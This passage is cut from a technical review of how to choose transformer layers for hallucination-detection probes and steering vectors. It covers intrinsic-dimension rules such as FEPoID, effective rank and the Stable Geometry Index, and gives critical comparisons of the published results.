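|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.807 | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.737 | 0.790 | 0.821 | 0.858 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.724 | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.834 |
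| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.648 | 0.706 | 0.740 | 0.786 |

Shortening the answer raises FEPoID's score by 0.079 on average. Switching from the highest-ID layer to the FEPoID layer adds 0.046 on full answers and 0.036 on shortened ones. In the instruction-tuned Llama, shortening the answer adds 0.150, far more than switching layers does. Mistral gains only 0.016 from shortening because it usually stops after one sentence.

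Shortening the answers also helped detectors that don't depend on a choice of layer. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the score for predictive entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities, rose from 0.582 to 0.764. Comparing shortened answers at FEPoID's layer with full answers at the last layer would therefore overstate the benefit of the layer rule, because most of the gain would come from shortening the answers.

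After the cut, FEPoID still led validation loss by an average of 0.003. It was best or tied for best in 19 of the 25 combinations, and no other rule beat it by more than 0.0073. Shortening the answers hardly changed the estimated dimension at the selected layers, even though detection improved a lot. The height of the peak is therefore a poor measure of how well a probe will work there, but FEPoID uses only the peak's position.

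### Sensitivity to the look-ahead window

Wang and colleagues used $w = 7$ for the four larger models and $w = 3$ for the smallest. They report that performance is stable across a wide range of windows. The exception is TriviaQA with shortened answers, where larger windows give visibly better results.

The rule is more sensitive to the window size $w$ than this suggests. On the invented profile, FEPoID selects layer 6 for $w = 2$, 3 or 4, but layer 2 for any other window. With $w = 1$, it compares each peak only with the next layer, which is lower by definition, so it never discards a peak. With $w = 5$ or more, the window for layer 2 extends past the top of the main peak, so the curve no longer rises at every step within it. The second condition then fails, and the rule keeps the false peak.

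A window can also be too short. Suppose the dimension has an early bump of 14, and the next six layers have dimensions 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. With $w = 3$, the window includes values only up to 12, so the rule keeps the bump. With $w = 6$, it includes the 15, so the rule discards the bump. Widening the window can therefore move the choice in either direction.

Requiring an unbroken rise also makes the rule sensitive to noise. At $w = 7$, the curve has to rise six times in a row to rule out a false peak, so one low estimate is enough to keep it. A simple precaution is to compute the choice for several windows and several samples of text. If the selected layer jumps between layer 2 and the middle of the network, the profile needs to be checked by eye.

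Researchers should fix both the window and the definition of the onset before they look at detection scores. However, window settings of 7 for one model and 3 for another give little guidance for a new model.

### The missing middle-layer baseline

The paper uses the middle layer for EigenScore, a detector that measures how much the vectors of ten sampled answers differ, but none of its probe results use a fixed middle layer. EigenScore did quite a bit worse at its layer than at the best one, but a layer that is poor for measuring variation between answers can still be good for a trained probe.

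The probe baselines include the last layer, and FEPoID beats it on average in every model shown. Like the earlier comparisons of intermediate and last layers, this result doesn't show whether using the profile is better than simply avoiding the final layers.

This omission matters more because all the language models come from the Llama and Mistral families. The models from these families that Cheng and colleagues measured have broad peaks around the middle layer, so a first-peak rule and a middle-layer rule are likely to pick similar layers.

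A separate study gives a rough idea of how the middle layer would have done. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of the same two instruction-tuned models and of Qwen2.5-7B, all compressed to 4-bit weights. The best layers for linear probes on three natural-language datasets were:

| Model | Middle layer | TruthfulQA | HaluEval questions | FEVER |
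|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 of 28 | 19 | 19 | 20 |

Aiersilan estimates that always using about layer 15 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 20 in Qwen would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 on any dataset. For Llama and Mistral, these are almost exactly the middle layers. FEPoID's lead over the highest-ID rule is larger than 0.02, so a fixed middle layer could plausibly have achieved much of the same improvement.

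That comparison is only approximate. Aiersilan's probes judged answers supplied by the datasets, while Wang and colleagues used answers that the models wrote. Each dataset had only 400 items, 80 of them for testing, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Aiersilan also chose the fixed layers after seeing the results.

Qwen would be a better test of FEPoID because its best layers are well past the middle, at about 70% depth. If its first effective peak is near layer 19 or 20, FEPoID would point to the best layers when the middle-layer rule does not. If the peak is near layer 14, both rules would miss them.

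Fixed depths are still used as defaults. For example, the untuned version of the hallucination detector in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reads the layer at 60% depth, a setting chosen before the experiments. Randomly chosen layers are also a useful baseline. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), which tries to locate the false words within an answer, one random set of layers did as well as or better than the specially selected layers in a small model, SmolLM2. This was a single draw, but it shows that a selection method can easily look useful when many other layers would work as well.

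### Other tasks and models

The results on summaries and the three extra linear-probe tasks suggest that FEPoID also works outside question answering. But all of these tasks depend on meaning, and the explanation for the first peak predicts that FEPoID will succeed on such tasks. The paper doesn't test FEPoID on properties such as sentence length or the presence of particular words, which other researchers often found easiest to read from layers before the peak.

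Wang and colleagues also tested a vision transformer that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy rose up to the last layer, and the dimension peaked one layer earlier. FEPoID selected that second-to-last layer with windows from 2 to 5. This is good evidence that the rule can select a layer outside the middle when the dimension peaks there, although choosing the last layer would have been slightly better and required no computation.

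Choosing a layer this way may be harder for reasoning tasks. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes probes that detect errors partway through a solution. In two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, performance formed a broad plateau in the upper-middle layers and was highest at layer 23. The smaller model's AUROC at that layer was 0.726 (interval 0.708 to 0.745), and the interval overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. A selection rule would therefore only need to pick a layer on the plateau. But Zhang, Shen and colleagues found a dip in dimension in the middle layers on reasoning traces, so the first peak could be much too early. FEPoID would not detect this, because it returns a layer whenever the profile has a peak.

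High dimension doesn't always mark a better layer either. In the encoders Batra and colleagues tested, the layer with the highest dimension did worse than the last layer. Across 21 comparisons on video datasets, *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports an average regret of 9.97% for the layer with the highest local dimension, 4.47% for the layer with the lowest, and 2.49% for the final layer. In one model, layers with higher dimension did better on cooking videos (a correlation of 0.94) but worse at grouping clips of human actions (−0.66). Neither study tested the first-peak rule, but a rule that always picks a peak can't adjust for tasks where lower dimension marks the better layer.

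## Intrinsic dimension compared with other label-free ways to choose a probe layer

Intrinsic dimension is one of many quantities researchers can compute at every layer without labels. Batra and colleagues compared 21 label-free rules for choosing a layer in 12 small encoders. Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension did worse than always using the last layer. Their best rule adds intrinsic dimension to several other measures and to a built-in preference for layers about four fifths of the way through the network.

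### Effective rank and intrinsic dimension

The best single measure in that comparison was effective rank, which describes how evenly a layer's vectors spread over the straight-line directions of the space. To compute it, a researcher stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix and finds its singular values $\sigma_i$. Each one measures how far the vectors extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives its share $p_i$, and

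$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Suppose a layer's vectors extend in four directions. If all four singular values are 4, each share is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If the singular values are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8125, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.0625, and the effective rank is about 2.0. The vectors still extend in four directions, but most of their spread is along one of them.

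Effective rank counts the directions of spread in the whole cloud of points, while intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which a point can move without leaving the cloud. A long wire coiled evenly through a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because one number locates any point along it, but its effective rank is close to three. Effective rank can also be the lower of the two. If 10,000 points evenly fill a rod 10 units long and 1 unit wide and deep, the effective rank measured from the rod's centre is about 1.8, because most of the spread is along its length. The intrinsic dimension is close to three, because neighbouring points are much closer together than the rod is thick.

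Before effective rank was used to choose layers, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) used it in *RankMe* to choose between training runs of image models without labels. They argued that a linear classifier can separate classes more easily when its input varies in more directions. They tested 110 models trained by five methods and found that, among models trained by the same method, those with higher effective rank were usually more accurate. But some high-rank models did poorly, so they describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. They also warn against using effective rank for anything except comparing runs of the same method, and their experiments don't directly support using it to compare the layers of one model.

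### The Stable Geometry Index

Batra and colleagues call their combined rule the Stable Geometry Index. It gives each layer $\ell$ a score

$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell$$

and picks the layer with the highest score. Before adding the measures, the rule rescales each one across the layers of the same model on the same dataset, so that the lowest layer gets about 0 and the highest about 1.

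The capacity term is $C_\ell = Z_\ell(1 + Z_\ell)$, where $Z_\ell$ is the layer's effective rank on a logarithmic scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The layer with the highest effective rank gets 2, and a layer halfway up the scale gets 0.75.

The residual term $R_\ell$ depends on how closely the singular values follow a power law, meaning that they form a straight line when plotted against their rank on logarithmic axes. The formula gives the highest value, 1, to the layer that fits worst, although the paper describes the term as measuring the quality of the fit.

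The stability term $S_\ell$ has three parts. Two use the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, and both favour layers where it is low. The third is the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension, again on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the estimates in a model range from 8 to 20, a layer at 8 gets 0, a layer at 12 gets 0.63 and the layer at 20 gets 1.

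The depth term $P_\ell$ does not depend on the vectors. It is a rescaled version of $d^4(1-d)$, where $d$ is the relative depth. This function is highest at $d = 4/5$. In a 12-layer model, layer 10 gets 1, layer 9 gets 0.98, layer 6 gets 0.39 and the last layer gets 0. Batra and colleagues chose this shape because earlier probing studies often found the best layers in the later middle of the network.

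The highest possible total is just under 7. Intrinsic dimension can contribute at most 1, the same as the depth term and half as much as effective rank.

### How the single measures performed

The main test covers 12 encoders, with 66 to 572 million parameters, on eight datasets. For each pair of encoder and dataset, the researchers used two ways of turning a text into one vector and two kinds of probe. That should give 384 results, and they report 383. The tasks were classifying single texts, classifying pairs of texts and rating how similar two sentences are. These are the average results for some of the rules:

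| Rule | Gain over last layer (points) | Regret (points) | Hit@1 | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle layer | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.285 | 0.517 |
| Highest effective rank (RankMe) | 0.45 | 2.55 | 0.238 | 0.428 |
| Last layer | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.235 | 0.389 |
| Lowest condition number | −0.90 | 3.89 | 0.196 | 0.371 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 3.89 | 0.154 | 0.347 |
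| Highest IsoScore (evenness of spread) | −2.07 | 5.06 | 0.159 | 0.352 |

The index recovers 40% of the possible gain over the last layer, while intrinsic dimension alone loses 0.90 points. The layer with the highest dimension is among the best three 34.7% of the time in these encoders, compared with about 24% for a randomly chosen layer. But the last layer does better than either and requires no computation. Batra and colleagues call intrinsic dimension a useful diagnostic but not a reliable selector by itself.

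The reported 95% confidence interval for the index's gain over the last layer is 0.85 to 1.54 points. This is probably too narrow because it treats the 383 results as independent, when about four come from each pair of encoder and dataset. If those four were perfectly correlated, the interval would be twice as wide, from about 0.5 to 1.9 points. The index would still beat the last layer, but correlation between pairs that share an encoder or a dataset may widen the interval further.

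In one experiment, layers chosen by intrinsic dimension did better than the last layers but worse than random ones. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) joined the vectors from four layers of ModernBERT, a 22-layer encoder, and trained one probe on the result. On two datasets of voice-assistant requests, the four layers chosen by intrinsic dimension scored 73.7% and 90.4%, compared with 63.4% and 79.2% for the last four layers and 77.5% and 93.9% for four random layers. The paper's own method, which uses labels, beat the random layers by only 1.0 and 0.6 points.

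One explanation is that layers with similar dimension are often neighbours and hold much of the same information, while random layers are usually farther apart. This would be a problem only when choosing several layers. The random result may also come from a single draw. Even so, if the only comparison had been with the last four layers, intrinsic dimension would have looked like a good selector.

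In larger models that generate text, intrinsic dimension picked better layers than effective rank, the reverse of the result in small encoders. In the hallucination tests by Wang and colleagues, the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension gave an average AUROC of 0.720 across five models, compared with 0.681 for the layer with the highest effective rank. Effective rank also took nearly three times as long to compute.

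### Whether a higher dimension is better

The Stable Geometry Index is based on the assumption that a higher intrinsic dimension and a lower condition number are good signs. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) found that both had the opposite relationship with accuracy. The study computed each metric on the last layer of 260 image models and compared it with accuracy on six datasets. Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable predictor, but lower values went with higher accuracy (rank correlations from −0.18 to −0.76).

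Arputharaj and colleagues also found that a higher condition number went with higher accuracy when they used a least-squares probe. Most of that relationship disappeared with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and they attribute the relationship to how the least-squares probe is solved. A measure can therefore appear to predict representation quality when it mostly predicts how well one kind of probe will train.

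These results compare different models rather than layers within one model, and whether higher dimension goes with better or worse performance can differ between the two comparisons. A better-trained model may have a lower dimension at its last layer even if the best layer inside each model has a high dimension. Still, the results make it risky to assume that layers with higher dimension are better without testing this across layers.

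Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, trained probes at every layer of 13 protein models for 15 tasks and computed TwoNN estimates on the same data. The last layer was best in only 21% of cases, so a good selection rule could have helped in most of them. But neither intrinsic dimension nor the other geometric measures they tried predicted which layer was best. This result directly challenges the proposal by Valeriani and colleagues, because it uses the same measures on the same type of model with many more tasks. It is a weaker test of any specific rule, since the paper compares the shapes of curves and doesn't report the regret from choosing the peak or the first minimum.

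Joeres and colleagues recommend sweeping the layers with a small labelled sample instead. In one family of models, probes trained on 15% of the data were enough to find a layer with at least 95% of the best layer's performance. Their software repeats the sweep with five random samples, warns the user if the results differ between samples, and picks the shallowest layer within 2% of the best.

### How much the depth preference contributes

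Batra and colleagues removed each term of the index in turn:

| Version of the index | Gain over last layer (points) | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 1.20 | 0.517 |
| Without stability, including intrinsic dimension | 0.94 | 0.478 |
| Without depth | 0.73 | 0.449 |
| Without residual | 0.72 | 0.473 |
| Without capacity | 0.00 | 0.454 |
| Depth counted twice | 0.38 | 0.441 |

Effective rank matters most. Removing the depth term reduces the gain by 0.47 points, or 39%, and lowers Hit@3 more than any other removal. Removing the stability term reduces the gain least, by 0.26 points, but that term includes both condition-number parts as well as intrinsic dimension. No ablation removes intrinsic dimension alone, so its contribution is unknown.

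The paper also reports how each term differs between the best layer and the last layer. A positive number means that the term correctly favours the best layer:

| Task | Residual | Capacity | Stability | Depth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying single texts | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Classifying pairs | 0.00 | −0.22 | −0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Rating similarity | −0.23 | −0.72 | −0.17 | 0.71 | −0.41 |

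For single texts, all four terms favour the better layer on average. For pairs, the geometric terms together favour the last layer, and only the depth term reverses this. For similarity ratings, the geometric terms favour the last layer too strongly for the depth term to reverse. The depth term always gives the last layer 0, so it can never favour that layer. This gives the depth term an advantage in this comparison, and it helps the index whenever the last layer is the baseline.

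The comparison lacks a baseline that uses a fixed layer at four fifths of the depth, which the depth term alone would choose. Two results suggest that this layer wouldn't match the whole index. Counting the depth term twice cut the gain to 0.38 points, which is hard to explain if a layer near four fifths were usually the best choice. In 84 of the 383 cases, the index also chose a layer in the first fifth of the network, where the depth term is close to zero, so the geometric terms must have produced those choices. The average gain in these cases was 2.30 points. A fixed layer could still account for a good part of the overall average gain, and testing it would have needed no new probes.

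The formula may also suit these encoders and datasets better than others, since the researchers used the same 383 results to justify its form and to report its success. A smaller test on four other models is reassuring, because the index beat the last layer by 5.11 points in DeBERTa-v3-large, 4.96 in Mamba-2.8B, 2.78 in XLM-RoBERTa-large and 0.89 in Qwen3.5-4B, though the Qwen figure comes from only six results.

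Probing at a fixed depth has been properly tested in larger models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. The residual stream at 60% depth beat the last layer in eight of the nine models, and by about 0.5 points on average across all nine. The researchers chose 60% after seeing the results, so the rule might do slightly worse on new models. A label-free selector should still have to beat this simple baseline.

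### The best layer depends on the readout

A readout turns a text's token vectors into the one vector that a probe receives. Across all 25 models that Batra and colleagues probed, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs where the readout averaged the token vectors. Where the readout was the vector of the CLS token, an encoder's summary token, the best layer was in the last third in 66.8% of runs.

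These figures come from different mixes of tasks, because the averaged runs only classified single texts while the CLS runs covered every type of task. The difference remains for single texts alone, where a layer in the first third came within 0.01 of the best score in 83.2% of averaged runs and 20.6% of CLS runs.

A likely reason is that the CLS vector is identical for every text before the first layer, and the model needs several layers of attention to move information into it. An average over tokens includes information about the words from the start, before any attention, and words such as "refund" or "football" may be enough to identify a topic. This would also explain why the depth term suits CLS vectors better than averages.

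Changing the readout from CLS vectors to averaged vectors can improve a probe more than tuning its layer. In 107 matched comparisons on single texts, averaged vectors at their best layer beat CLS vectors at their best layer 96.3% of the time, by 8.3 points on average. In the main test, the oracle layer beat the last layer by only 3.00 points.

Odonnat and colleagues found something similar inside each layer. They also probed the rescaled copy of the residual stream that goes into the MLP. At 60% depth, that copy beat the last layer's residual stream by 2.44 points on average, about five times the gain from the residual stream at the same depth. The rescaling may simply make the probe easier to train, but a dimension profile of the residual stream wouldn't reveal the difference.

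Averaging over tokens doesn't always favour early layers. Odonnat and colleagues also averaged, and the best depth for their rescaled vectors was about 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The early peaks may therefore be specific to small encoders or to easier tasks. A rule like "choose an early layer for averaged vectors" would need testing on each type of model.

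### Why the hallucination results look better

Intrinsic dimension failed in small encoders, while FEPoID, the first-peak rule, succeeded at detecting false answers. These results are compatible because Batra and colleagues tested only the layer with the highest dimension, which also did worse than the first peak in the hallucination tests. If encoders also have a high late peak, choosing the first peak could help there too, but nobody has reported testing this.

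Choosing the layer at the first peak in intrinsic dimension may not help with every readout. The best layers for CLS vectors are usually late, so a first peak in the early or middle layers would often be too shallow. The first peak could work better for averaged vectors. Wang and colleagues found that it matched the best layer, but that result may depend on their use of last-token vectors.

Sampling could also explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues computed their measures from about 10,000 examples for most datasets. Batra and colleagues used 10% of each training set, which is about 55,000 examples for the largest dataset but only about 367 for MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs. With 367 vectors, a dimension estimate has a standard error of at least 5%, which is enough to move the maximum between layers of similar dimension. A small sample also limits effective rank, which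 can't exceed the number of vectors, and most of these encoders have a width of at least 768. But noise can't be the main cause if the rule also fails on the largest datasets, so a breakdown by dataset would help test this explanation.

### A fair joint test

A fair test would run all the rules on the same stored vectors. It would include small encoders as well as large text-generating models, and some models whose first peak is far from the middle layer, such as OPT-6.7B. The tasks should cover surface properties as well as meaning, because otherwise a rule that works only for meaning would seem to work for everything. Each readout would need its own dimension profile, computed from the same number of distinct texts, with the look-ahead window fixed in advance.

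The label-free rules to compare are the first peak, the highest dimension, the highest effective rank and the full index. The comparison should also include the index without its dimension part and without its depth term. The simple baselines are the last layer, a random layer and fixed layers at 50%, 60% and 80% of the depth. A sweep using 15% of the labels should also be included, since anyone training a probe already has some labels.

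In early runs by Acharya and colleagues, deeper models had more candidate layers, so their best score was more likely to be high by chance. To correct for this, they later probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. Using the same number of candidates would also make Hit@3 comparable between models, though the spacing has to be fine enough to include the peak.

The main result should be the difference in regret between each rule and the best fixed depth, with that depth chosen on other models. Its confidence interval should come from resampling whole models and whole datasets, because results from the same model are not independent.

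## Choosing a layer for a steering vector

Adding a steering vector often changes behaviour most at a different layer from the one where the trait is easiest to read. No published study seems to have steered a model at the layer where the intrinsic dimension of ordinary text peaks and compared the result with a sweep over layers. The closest evidence uses the intrinsic dimension of the examples that define the steering vector, and that dimension only weakly predicts where steering works.

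### Computing and adding the vector

Researchers usually start with pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour they want to change. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) give an example for agreeableness. The prompt asks whether the model would say that kindness to others is important, and offers "yes" and "no" as lettered options. The positive text ends with the letter for "yes", and the negative text ends with the letter for "no". They assign the letters at random so that the vector doesn't favour one letter.

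Let $a_\ell(x)$ be the last token's vector in the residual stream at layer $\ell$. With $n$ pairs, the mean-difference vector is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_\ell(x_i^+) - a_\ell(x_i^-)\right]$$

The subtraction removes most of what the two texts share, such as the topic of the question. The researcher then adds $\alpha v_\ell$ to the stream at some or all token positions.

The two examples in a pair can have different prompts. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour with prompts on which it doesn't, because the activations at an answer added to a prompt may differ from those at the prompt's own tokens.

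Researchers also set the strength $\alpha$ in different ways, which affects comparisons between layers. Some add the mean difference at its original length, which can vary with depth. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) rescales the vector at each layer so that its length is a fixed share of the current activation's length. The relative strength of steering across layers differs between these two conventions, so they can give different best layers. The best layer can also change with the strength chosen within one convention. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it was layer 18 when the added vector had 8% of the activation's length and layer 20 when it had 12%.

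A vector can also fail because it contains something besides the intended behaviour. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, made vectors that lead models to explain things by analogy. About a tenth of one vector's length came from the direction for the word "Imagine", and the model's output collapsed at high strengths. Xu fixed this by removing that direction from the vector. A poor result at one layer therefore doesn't always mean the layer is unsuitable.

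### Readable layers and steerable layers

Researchers often use probe accuracy to choose which layers to steer. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ranks the layers by probe accuracy and steers at the top few. Vogels and colleagues instead test each layer's steering vector as a classifier on the data that produced it, and steer at every layer where its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is above 0.7.

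Wang, Dang and colleagues tested whether the most readable layer is also the best place to steer. They studied three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognise five emotions at each layer, then added vectors for emotions at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the generated text. The layers in this table count from zero:

| Model | Number of layers | Middle layer | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
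|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 14 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 16 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 18 | 10 | 19 |

The best layers for probing and steering are 7 to 10 layers apart. The middle layer is closer to the best steering layer in all three models, and only one layer away in two of them.

The paper's headline result, a 26-fold difference in steering effect, exaggerates the importance of the layer because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Adding the joy vector only at layer 18 of the Qwen model raised the probability of joy by 0.15, compared with 0.02 when it was added only at layer 27. These results come from only 30 prompts, and their confidence intervals overlap. In a larger sweep over all 28 layers, the effect for joy was also highest at layer 18, at 0.19, and was close to zero in the last three layers.

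The distance between the best layers for probing and steering also depends on how researchers define the best probing layer. In the Qwen model, probe accuracy had already reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20, the best layer for steering. Choosing the earliest layer with near-maximum probe accuracy would therefore have found the right layer for steering. The probes were also trained on audio or images and tested on text, so a probe trained on text alone might have peaked at a different layer.

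Wang, Dang and colleagues suggest that steering works best once the model has formed a stable representation but before it has settled on a word. They checked this using the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer. In the Qwen model, the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 most likely tokens at layer 23, a few layers after the best steering layer. They turned this idea into a formula for the steering effect at layer $\ell$:

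$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\ p_\ell - \theta)\,\max(0,\ \ell_{\max} - \ell - \tau)$$

Here $p_\ell$ is probe accuracy and $\ell_{\max}$ is the last layer. The effect is high when the emotion is readable and many layers remain. The formula gave the right layer for Qwen but missed by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM. Even the Qwen and Phi-4 results are weak evidence, because the researchers fitted $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model and so had two adjustable numbers to match one best layer.

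They also describe the range of best steering layers, from 48% to 74% of the way through the network, as stable across architectures. That claim rests mainly on two models. Steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers in and around this range raised the probability of joy by only 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero. When steering has so little effect, a comparison of many layers is weak evidence for which one is best.

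### Late layers for single-token facts

The best layer to steer can be much later when the goal is to change one word. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied prompts with one-token answers, such as sums, opposites and the next month in a sequence. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

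Billa proposes using logit-lens accuracy to guide the choice of layer. This is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is already the top token at a given layer. It was zero in the first 16 layers and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The next table shows which layer this rule selected for each type of prompt, and how much of the best layer's steering effect the selected layer achieved.

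| Type of prompt | Best steering layer | Layer with highest logit-lens accuracy | Share of the best effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Opposites, plurals and tenses | 23 | 24 | 99.7% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% |

The rule works in four cases and fails completely in the fifth. The vectors for some prompts are also based on very few examples of the target answer, including three for analogies and four for opposites, plurals and tenses. Layer 23 is within one layer of the best in every case, but the table doesn't show how much of the effect it achieves.

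Choosing a layer slightly too early or too late can hurt steering much more than it usually hurts probes. For analogies, steering at layer 21 instead of layer 24 achieved only 8% of the best effect. A dimension-profile landmark that is three layers away from the best layer could therefore be adequate for a probe but useless for steering.

According to Billa, the best layers are late because a vector added near the end passes through few further computations, so its effect depends mainly on which tokens the output matrix associates with it. A separating direction may exist at layer 5 without corresponding to the target token. When Billa tried to make models answer "Paris" to questions about London, steering at the middle layer had no effect in either Gemma-2-2B or OLMo-2-1B, but steering at a later layer worked in both.

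Steering at the middle layer worked for refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Refusal affects a whole response, so the model may need the later layers to turn the change into suitable words. If the best layers for refusal and single-token facts are far apart, a rule that selects one layer per model can't suit both.

These results suggest that the dimension peak is often too early to steer at when changing single-token facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, logit-lens accuracy was highest at layers 25 to 31, while in the closely related Llama-3-8B, the dimension peak measured by Cheng and colleagues is mostly over by layer 20. Joshi and colleagues also found that answers usually become readable with the logit lens after the peak. This evidence is indirect because none of these studies measured dimension and steering together.

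### The direction and the number of layers

A good probe's weights may also be a poor steering vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared a range of directions for each concept. In a sweep over layers for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations. The best steering direction was generally closer to the mean difference. A researcher who steers with probe weights and gets no effect should therefore try the mean difference before rejecting the layer.

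Later layers may also undo a change made at a single layer. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering with probe weights at a layer where the probes performed close to their best. Probes at the next few layers could detect the change, but it soon disappeared and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When steering was applied at a range of layers, the change lasted through to the output. A selector that picks one layer may therefore fail because steering at one layer isn't enough.

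### Best layers in full sweeps

Xu's study is useful for comparing steering depths because it covers seven pairs of models, each with a base model, trained mainly to continue text, and a version tuned to follow instructions. Xu tried steering towards analogies at every layer. Another language model scored 100 responses per setting from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance to the question and use of analogy, and Xu took the layer with the highest combined score as the best.

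| Model | Layers | Best layer, base | Relative depth, base | Score, base | Best layer, instruct | Relative depth, instruct | Score, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2 | 0.08 | 1.38 | 9 | 0.35 | 3.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 5 | 0.12 | 1.36 | 18 | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 16 | 0.35 | 3.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 0.47 | 2.35 | 11 | 0.34 | 3.12 |
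| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 2.57 | 18 | 0.64 | 3.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 29 | 0.60 | 3.05 | 24 | 0.50 | 3.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 2.67 | 25 | 0.39 | 3.20 |

In the instruction-tuned models, the best relative depth ranges from 0.34 to 0.64 and averages 0.43. The middle layer is at most seven layers from the best one. Xu doesn't report how well the middle layer performed, so we don't know how much worse it is than the best layer.

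The very early layers that the sweep selected for the Gemma base models are probably not meaningful, because a sweep selects the highest-scoring layer even when no layer works. The models scored low and nearly the same at every layer because they mostly continued the text instead of following the instruction.

The best layer for steering Qwen-2.5-32B was 45 in the base model and 25 in the instruction-tuned version, although the two share the same architecture and pretraining. A fixed-depth rule would select the same layer in both. A dimension profile could account for the difference only if it changed a lot during instruction tuning, and Janapati and Ji found that fine-tuning mostly affects dimension in later layers.

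Some of that 20-layer difference may be noise. In the final test on 300 new prompts, steering raised the instruction-tuned version's score only from 2.98 to 3.28, while the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 2.98 to 3.78. At the chosen layer, steering also barely changed the model's output probabilities. Several layers could have nearly the same true score, and 100 responses per setting may be too few to tell them apart. Repeating the sweep on separate sets of prompts would show whether layer 25 scores highest each time.

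Xu also looked for a marker that could predict the best layer without testing the model's responses. The paper uses the transition where the analogy vector's direction stops changing quickly from layer to layer and becomes stable. In the seven instruction-tuned models, this transition came 6 to 21 layers after the best layer, and the middle layer was always closer to the best layer. These results don't support the paper's description of the best layers as consistently close to the transition.

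### The intrinsic dimension of the contrast examples

Bhattarai and Alhanai asked which properties of the contrast examples predict successful steering. They used six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets cover 26 personality traits and attitudes, five kinds of truthfulness and seven areas of safety. They computed the vectors from half of each dataset and tested them on the other half.

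They measured success by steerability. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the unwanted answer from the logit of the wanted one, where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. They averaged this difference over the test questions at several steering strengths, then fitted a straight line whose slope is the steerability. For example, if the average difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5.

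They then compared steerability with four properties of the training examples at each layer:

- **Signal-to-noise ratio** compares the distance between the positive and negative averages with the variation inside each group.
- **Mean alignment** is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector.
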